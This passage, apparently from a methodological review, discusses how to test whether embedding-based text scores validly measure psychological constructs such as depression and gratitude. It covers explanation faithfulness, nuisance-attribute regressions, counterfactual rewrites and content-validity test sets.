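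But recurrence doesn't make a label correct. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider the evidence for a label weak if it comes only from selected examples that activate the feature. The evidence is moderate if the label can be used to predict which unseen texts activate the feature, and stronger if the label also holds for hard cases and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. For a feature labelled "feeling hopeless", the hard cases would include "I no longer feel hopeless", "my brother feels hopeless" and "the match was hopeless". Easy examples are a weaker test. The survey cites experiments in which standard interpretability scores were about as high for language models with random parameters as for trained ones in several settings.

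### When to rely on which explanation

The safest explanations follow from the scoring formula, such as each sentence's share of a paragraph's average score. But a sentence's share doesn't predict how the average would change if the sentence were deleted. If three sentences score .6, .3 and .3, their average is .4, and the last one contributes .1. Deleting it raises the average to .45, because it scored below the average.

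BiLRP has the best test results for comparing two texts word by word with an unmodified encoder. Its results are strongest for patterns across many sentence pairs, such as a general reliance on matching nouns, because random errors in individual explanations tend to cancel when averaged. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, such as those from treating attention weights as constants. Integrated Jacobians are a reasonable choice if the researcher uses the adjusted encoder to produce the scores, reports the error of the sum for the layer used, and shows that the conclusion holds with another reference.

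When a researcher wants to base a conclusion on a single highlighted phrase in a patient's text, the attribution is best treated as a suggestion to test. The researcher can rewrite the phrase in several natural ways, leave the rest of the text unchanged, and check whether the score moves as expected. If "can't see the point" gets a large attribution but replacing it with "look forward to the start" hardly changes the score, the attribution can't support a conclusion based on that phrase.

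A sparse feature belongs in an explanation of a depression score if it reappears when the autoencoder is retrained and its label predicts when it activates. The label has to be tested on the kind of text under study, including passages where the writer denies a symptom or is talking about someone else. Testing it on Wikipedia sentences doesn't show that it works for clinic intake texts. Together, the features should also account for most of the variation in the score.

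## Can an explanation show that a score measures its construct?

Even an explanation that passes every test of faithfulness can accompany a bad measure, and a good measure can come with a false explanation.

| | The score measures depression | The score doesn't measure depression |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanation | It highlights "can't see the point", and rewriting that phrase lowers the score | It highlights "bed" and "getting up", which also give mattress reviews a high score |
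| Unfaithful explanation | It highlights "Monday", which has no effect on the score | It highlights "hopeless", but the score depends on clues to the writer's gender |

The bottom row shows why researchers should test faithfulness before drawing conclusions about validity. The explanation that highlights "Monday" might lead a researcher to discard a good measure, but the one that highlights "hopeless" is more dangerous because it makes a bad measure look good.

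A faithful explanation can show that a measure is invalid, but it can't establish by itself that a measure is valid. The causal view of validity requires two steps: depression must affect writing, and writing must affect the score. An explanation covers only the second step. If the score responds only to clues about gender, that step has failed, because depression doesn't change those clues. If the score responds to statements of hopelessness, the second step looks sound, but the explanation hasn't tested whether depression leads people to write such statements.

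Even concluding that a score does not measure its construct takes some care. The weight a regression gives to talk about work may serve only to cancel it out, as in the earlier two-coordinate example, and a score that responds slightly to mentions of beds may still mostly measure depression.

### Gratitude in Reddit comments

Li and colleagues tried part of their advice on a score for gratitude. The data came from *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), for which three to five people read each of 58,009 short Reddit comments and marked which of 27 emotions the writer expressed. The score uses a comment's embedding to estimate the probability that its labels include gratitude.

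They first checked whether the score was stable. They computed eight versions of it by combining two encoders, two ways of pooling and two treatments of the text (original, or lower-case without punctuation). On 2,000 comments, the versions had an intraclass correlation of .85, where 1 would mean identical scores, so the score doesn't depend much on these arbitrary choices. But the two encoders are closely related, and all eight versions could be measuring the same wrong thing.

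The next check was whether nuisance attributes $Z_k$ could predict the score $\hat C$:

$$\hat C=\alpha+\sum_k\gamma_kZ_k+\varepsilon$$

Length and style, such as the number of exclamation marks, explained 2% of the score's variance, while a "topic block" explained 78%. Li and colleagues built the topic block by counting the words in each comment, giving rare words more weight, and compressing the counts into fewer dimensions. They describe the score as "largely nuisance-recoverable" and treat such a result as a warning sign in their guidelines.

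Finally, they tested whether the score helped predict the human label $L$ once the nuisance attributes were already in the model:

$$L=\alpha+\beta\hat C+\sum_k\delta_kZ_k+u$$

The measure of accuracy was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen grateful comment ranks above a randomly chosen non-grateful one. It was .966 with the nuisance attributes alone and .983 with the score added. Adding the score halved the share of pairs in the wrong order, from 3.4% to 1.7%.

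### Is "thanks" a topic?

The topic block is built from the comments' own words, and Li and colleagues don't mention removing "thanks", so a high figure for the block isn't necessarily worrying, as it would be if the block contained only subjects such as films or football. In GoEmotions, "thanks" and "thank" are the two words most strongly associated with gratitude. Demszky and colleagues found that their classifier did better on gratitude than on any other emotion, which they attributed to its "overt lexical markers". *Conversations Gone Alright* (2021) detects gratitude with a fixed list of expressions that includes "thanks", "thank you" and "grateful for". Li and colleagues therefore probably treat as a nuisance the words that this study uses to measure gratitude.

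Li and colleagues' own results support this reading. The nuisance attributes alone identified gratitude with an AUC of .966, about as well as the best of the eight embedding scores. Attributes that captured only the topic of conversation could hardly do that. If the nuisance attributes predict the human labels this well, they will also predict any score that reproduces those labels, including a perfect one. The 78% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the variance in the labels the same attributes explain.

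The gain from adding the score is also ambiguous, because the embedding may capture context, such as the difference between "thanks" and "no thanks", or may only restore word information that the compression lost.

A better test would split the topic block into expressions of thanks and everything else. If everything else explained 10% of the score's variance, the score would be fairly distinct from topic, but if it explained 60%, the score might be responding to, say, requests for help. Someone would have to decide what counts as an expression of thanks, though. "For", "you" and "sharing" are also among the five words most typical of gratitude in GoEmotions, presumably because people write "thank you for sharing".

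An explanation can show that the score responds to "sharing", but we need a definition of gratitude to decide whether this is a problem. GoEmotions defines it as "a feeling of thankfulness and appreciation", according to *Uncovering the Causes of Emotions in Software Developer Communication Using Zero-shot LLMs* (2023). By that definition, "thanks" is a sign of gratitude that is sometimes wrong, rather than the construct itself or a nuisance attribute.

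For example, the score was wrongly high for a comment that begins "Yeah thank you you ungrateful" and continues with an insult. The raters hadn't marked it as gratitude. Suppose an attribution method attributes the high score to "thank you", and deleting those words lowers the score from .90 to .05 (invented numbers). The explanation would correctly identify the words that raised the score, even though the writer wasn't expressing gratitude.

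A single mistake like this doesn't make a measure invalid. Validity depends more on how common sarcasm is and where it occurs. If a researcher compared a friendly forum with a hostile one, sarcastic thanks could inflate the hostile forum's gratitude score.

The labels can also be wrong. Li and colleagues list a comment beginning "Daily would be great, but" among the grateful comments that the score missed. Those words don't express thanks, so unless the rest of the comment does, the raters may have mislabeled it.

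### The validity protocol

These checks are part of Li and colleagues' Construct Validity Protocol, which has three phases. In the first, researchers define the construct, list its facets and the main nuisance attributes, and collect texts that experts agree are high, low or borderline. Experts then look at how the score ranks these texts and judge which cues seem to drive the ranking. Explanations would help here, because without them the experts have to guess what the encoder responds to.

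In the second phase, researchers try to reduce the influence of nuisance attributes. They can change the text (for example, by replacing names with placeholders), remove from the embedding directions that predict a nuisance attribute, or change the scoring formula.

In the third phase, researchers report five kinds of evidence on "validity cards": stability, the tests against nuisance attributes, agreement with an independent measure, differences between groups known to differ, and prediction of later outcomes. For the prediction tests, Li and colleagues suggest including an outcome that the construct should not predict. For example, if a depression score predicted patients' shoe sizes, it would probably be picking up gender.

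The gratitude example covers only two of the five cards. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet applied the whole protocol to a new dataset, so its benefits and drawbacks are unknown.

### Subtracting a neutral rewrite

Their most original proposal, counterfactual neutralisation, changes the scoring formula. A language model rewrites each text to remove the construct but keep everything else, and the score of the rewrite is subtracted from that of the original:

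$$\hat C=f(e_{\text{obs}})-f(e_{\text{base}})$$

Here $e_{\text{obs}}$ is the embedding of the original text and $e_{\text{base}}$ that of the neutral version. Suppose a regression on the earlier toy embeddings, which have one coordinate for hopelessness and two for topic, has wrongly learned the weights (1; .5, 0). A hopeless text about work, (1; 3, 0), scores 2.5, and its neutral version, (0; 3, 0), scores 1.5. An equally hopeless text with twice as much about work, (1; 6, 0), scores 4, and its neutral version, (0; 6, 0), scores 3. Both differences are 1, so the topic cancels out. If the scores were instead cosines between the embeddings and the weight vector, the topic would not fully cancel, and the differences would be .26 and .14.

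Neutralisation wouldn't correct the sarcastic comment's score. A neutral version would have no "thank you" and would score low, so the difference between the two scores would still be large. Subtraction removes what the two versions share, and the misleading phrase is only in the original.

The method also relies on the rewrite changing nothing else, and Li and colleagues report no experiment that tests this. Other papers give mixed evidence. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), people who checked a language model's edits to scientific papers judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the reasoning, as intended, but only 79.4% were minimal. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) concedes that a rewrite may not isolate one aspect of language and recommends checking each kind of rewrite.

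In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied the problem in reward models, which score language models' answers during training. When they asked GPT-4o to change only the sentiment of a text, it also corrected typing errors. If the reward model gives lower scores to texts with such errors, comparing the original with the rewrite mixes the effect of sentiment with that of the corrections.

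The proposed remedy is to have a language model rewrite the text twice. Suppose a depressed person's text scores .80, of which .10 comes from typing errors. The first rewrite removes both the hopelessness and the errors, and scores .30. The difference of .50 overstates the effect of hopelessness because it includes the effect of the errors. The second rewrite restores the hopelessness but not the errors, and scores .70. The difference between the two rewrites is .40, which is the effect of hopelessness alone.

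Reber and colleagues prove that this works on average under two assumptions: the unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must be additive. For depression scores, the first assumption is doubtful because removing hopelessness will often shorten a text, while putting it back requires the language model to invent reasons for despair. The second is doubtful because a cosine isn't additive.

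### Seventeen papers

Li and colleagues also coded 17 papers from 2020 to 2025 that propose computational measures of social constructs, such as political ideology, hate and solidarity.

| Kind of evidence | Yes | Partial | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the construct | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Face or content validity | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Reliability or stability | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Convergent validity | 1 | 12 | 4 |
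| Discriminant validity | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Prediction of outside outcomes | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Causal methods for confounders | 0 | 14 | 3 |

None of the papers fully demonstrated discriminant validity, which would have required a formal test showing that the measure is distinct from nuisance attributes such as length, style or topic. A typical paper rated "partial" was a study of how teachers take up what their students say. It showed that its measure captures more than repetition of the student's words, but it didn't rule out other nuisance attributes.

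The table is weaker evidence about embedding scores than it may seem. Several of the papers, including *GoEmotions*, mainly present texts labelled by people. The codes also record whether a paper tested a property, not whether the measure passed, so one paper got a "yes" for stability after showing that its results were unstable. Li and colleagues suggest that future work use independent coders and report their agreement, but didn't do this themselves. Still, the lack of discriminant evidence is plausible and matches the gaps in the depression studies.

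### Matched questions and missing expressions

To control nuisance attributes, Fang, Nguyen and Oberski (2022), in *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions*, generated 5,436 survey questions from templates, so that two questions could differ in concept but not in form, or the reverse. For example, a question about "the state of health services" should be closer to one about "medical services" than to one about "religious services". Two Sentence-BERT models got 98.3% and 96.8% of such comparisons right. They did just as well (98.8% and 97.9%) when the question on the same concept had a different form and the question on another concept had the same form. Averaged vectors from plain BERT, fastText and GloVe didn't pass these tests reliably.

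Fang and colleagues also used probing, with random word vectors as a baseline. For concrete concepts, such as health services, the best encoder reached an accuracy of .93, and random vectors reached at most .55. For broader concepts, such as whether a question asks about a feeling or an expectation, no encoder beat the random vectors' accuracy of .20. Without that baseline, .20 would have looked like modest success, because always guessing the most common answer gave only .01.

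Random vectors are also a useful comparison for prediction. Fang and colleagues predicted 2,204 British people's answers to held-out survey questions from the people's backgrounds and the questions' embeddings. The best correlation was .41, but random vectors reached .34, so the semantic information in the embeddings added relatively little.

These tests check whether an embedding represents a question well. They don't show whether a person's score measures an attribute of that person, and they record only whether the right pair is closer, not by how much. A researcher could still adapt their design to psychological texts by writing matched statements that differ only in the symptom, or only in whether the writer affirms it.

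Low and colleagues test whether a measure misses important expressions of a construct. Clinicians rated how typical words and phrases are of problems such as self-harm or eating disorders. Only the most typical ones go into a "content validity test set", which is used to check what share of them the measure detects. Low and colleagues think this is closer to the meaning of content validity than Fang and colleagues' probing, because finding a property in an embedding doesn't show that a measure covers the construct.

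They tried the test on scores for 13 issues in text-message conversations with crisis counsellors. One score compared each clause of a conversation with a single typical phrase, while another used the whole list of typical phrases. Both had an average AUC of .82 against the counsellors' labels, but the single-phrase score detected only 51% of the typical expressions, while the full-list score detected all of them. The perfect result is partly circular, since the full-list score was built from the same phrases it was tested on. The 51% is more informative, because it revealed a problem that the AUC didn't.

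A measure that always answers yes would detect every expression in the test, so a high detection rate alone doesn't show that a measure is accurate. Gemma 2B, a small language model, detected 92% of the expressions but had an AUC of only .61, not far above the .50 expected by chance. The test also presents the phrases without context, so it doesn't show whether a measure recognises a denial.

Low and colleagues treat explanations mainly as evidence of face validity, which is whether a measure looks reasonable to the people concerned. A model that relies on "bulimia" but ignores "anorexia" would look unreasonable. For the strongest evidence of validity, they propose an experiment much like Gu's on mood. People are randomly assigned to a stressful or a relaxing task, and a valid anxiety score should be higher for the group given the stressful one. The experiment also tests whether feelings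 affect what people write, which no explanation of the encoder covers.

### From a suspicious feature to a test

Explanations and validity tests work best together when the explanations suggest what to test. For example, most of the absence items in Plank and colleagues' anchored depression score contain a negation, so an explanation could suggest testing whether the score responds to negation rather than to depression.

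Before looking at any scores, researchers would define depression and list the nuisance attributes, including negation, topic, length and clues to gender. They would also decide how to treat words that could reflect either the construct or a nuisance attribute, such as "thanks" in the gratitude example. If they decided afterwards, they could count whatever the score responds to as part of depression.

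They would then explain the scores of many texts, including some with wrong scores. If "not" and "can't" repeatedly lower the score, it may be responding to negation itself, which they would test by editing texts in two ways. Changing "I can't sleep" to "I lie awake all night" removes the negation but keeps the symptom, so the score should stay about the same. Changing it to "I can't complain" keeps the negation but removes the symptom, so the score should fall.

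*VoirDire* (2026) offers a useful format for planning such edits, which specifies the nuisance attribute, the words to change, the rule for changing them, and the conditions the edited text must meet. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) checks whether the intended attribute changed, whether the others stayed the same, and how many words changed. It also uses sentence embeddings to measure how similar the two versions are. A researcher testing an embedding score shouldn't select edits with the same encoder, since that would favour edits that barely change its embeddings. People who don't know the scores are better judges of whether an edit is suitable.

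Depressed and other clinic patients differed by only .12 standard deviations on the anchored score, so even a shift of .20 from removing one negation would be a serious problem.

The edits show what the model responds to, but not how much this matters among real patients. If all patients use negation about equally often, it can't distort comparisons between them. The last step is therefore to repeat Li and colleagues' two regressions on new texts, with the number of negations among the nuisance attributes and a clinician's diagnosis as the label. The texts should be new because researchers who look through enough explanations will find something suspicious by chance.

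Negation should also not predict the score much better than it predicts the diagnosis. A valid score may still correlate with negation, because depressed people may have more reason to write "can't". Controlling for negation could therefore remove part of the depression signal, so a small gain from adding the score wouldn't prove that the score is useless.

If the score fails, researchers can rewrite the absence items without negations and test the new version on another sample. If it passes, they have ruled out the nuisance attributes they tested, which is much stronger evidence than most published scores have.

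### When agreement with human labels is enough

Li and colleagues argue that a score needs this scrutiny even when it agrees with human judgement, because a correlation of .7 with human labels can come entirely from a confounder. In their example, people and toxicity classifiers may both treat African American English as toxic, and so agree because they share a bias.

A score that correlates highly with accurate labels can also make serious errors that people don't share. Suppose a score correlates .7 with accurate labels for depression, and the rest of its variance reflects gender. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women who are equally depressed on average, the average scores of men and women would still differ by 1.43 standard deviations. A study of gender differences in depression based on this score would be worthless, even though many researchers would consider a correlation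 of .7 high enough to publish.

Agreement with human labels can be enough if the claim is only about how readers understand a text. In *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text*, Deng and Li (2026) scored posts from a Chinese fitness app on constructs such as goal commitment. They interpret the scores as "expressed psychological salience", meaning how strongly the language reflects the construct, rather than as direct observations of the writer's state. Careful human coding comes close to defining what such a score should measure. Agreement with that coding would not be enough to show that users who write about commitment are more committed.

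Agreement is also enough when a score replaces human coders on more texts of the same kind, if researchers check that agreement on a random sample and within the groups they want to compare. A clinic that uses a score only to decide whom to interview first can judge it by how well it predicts the interview results. Comparing groups, tracking a patient through treatment and testing theories still require evidence that the score isolates depression.
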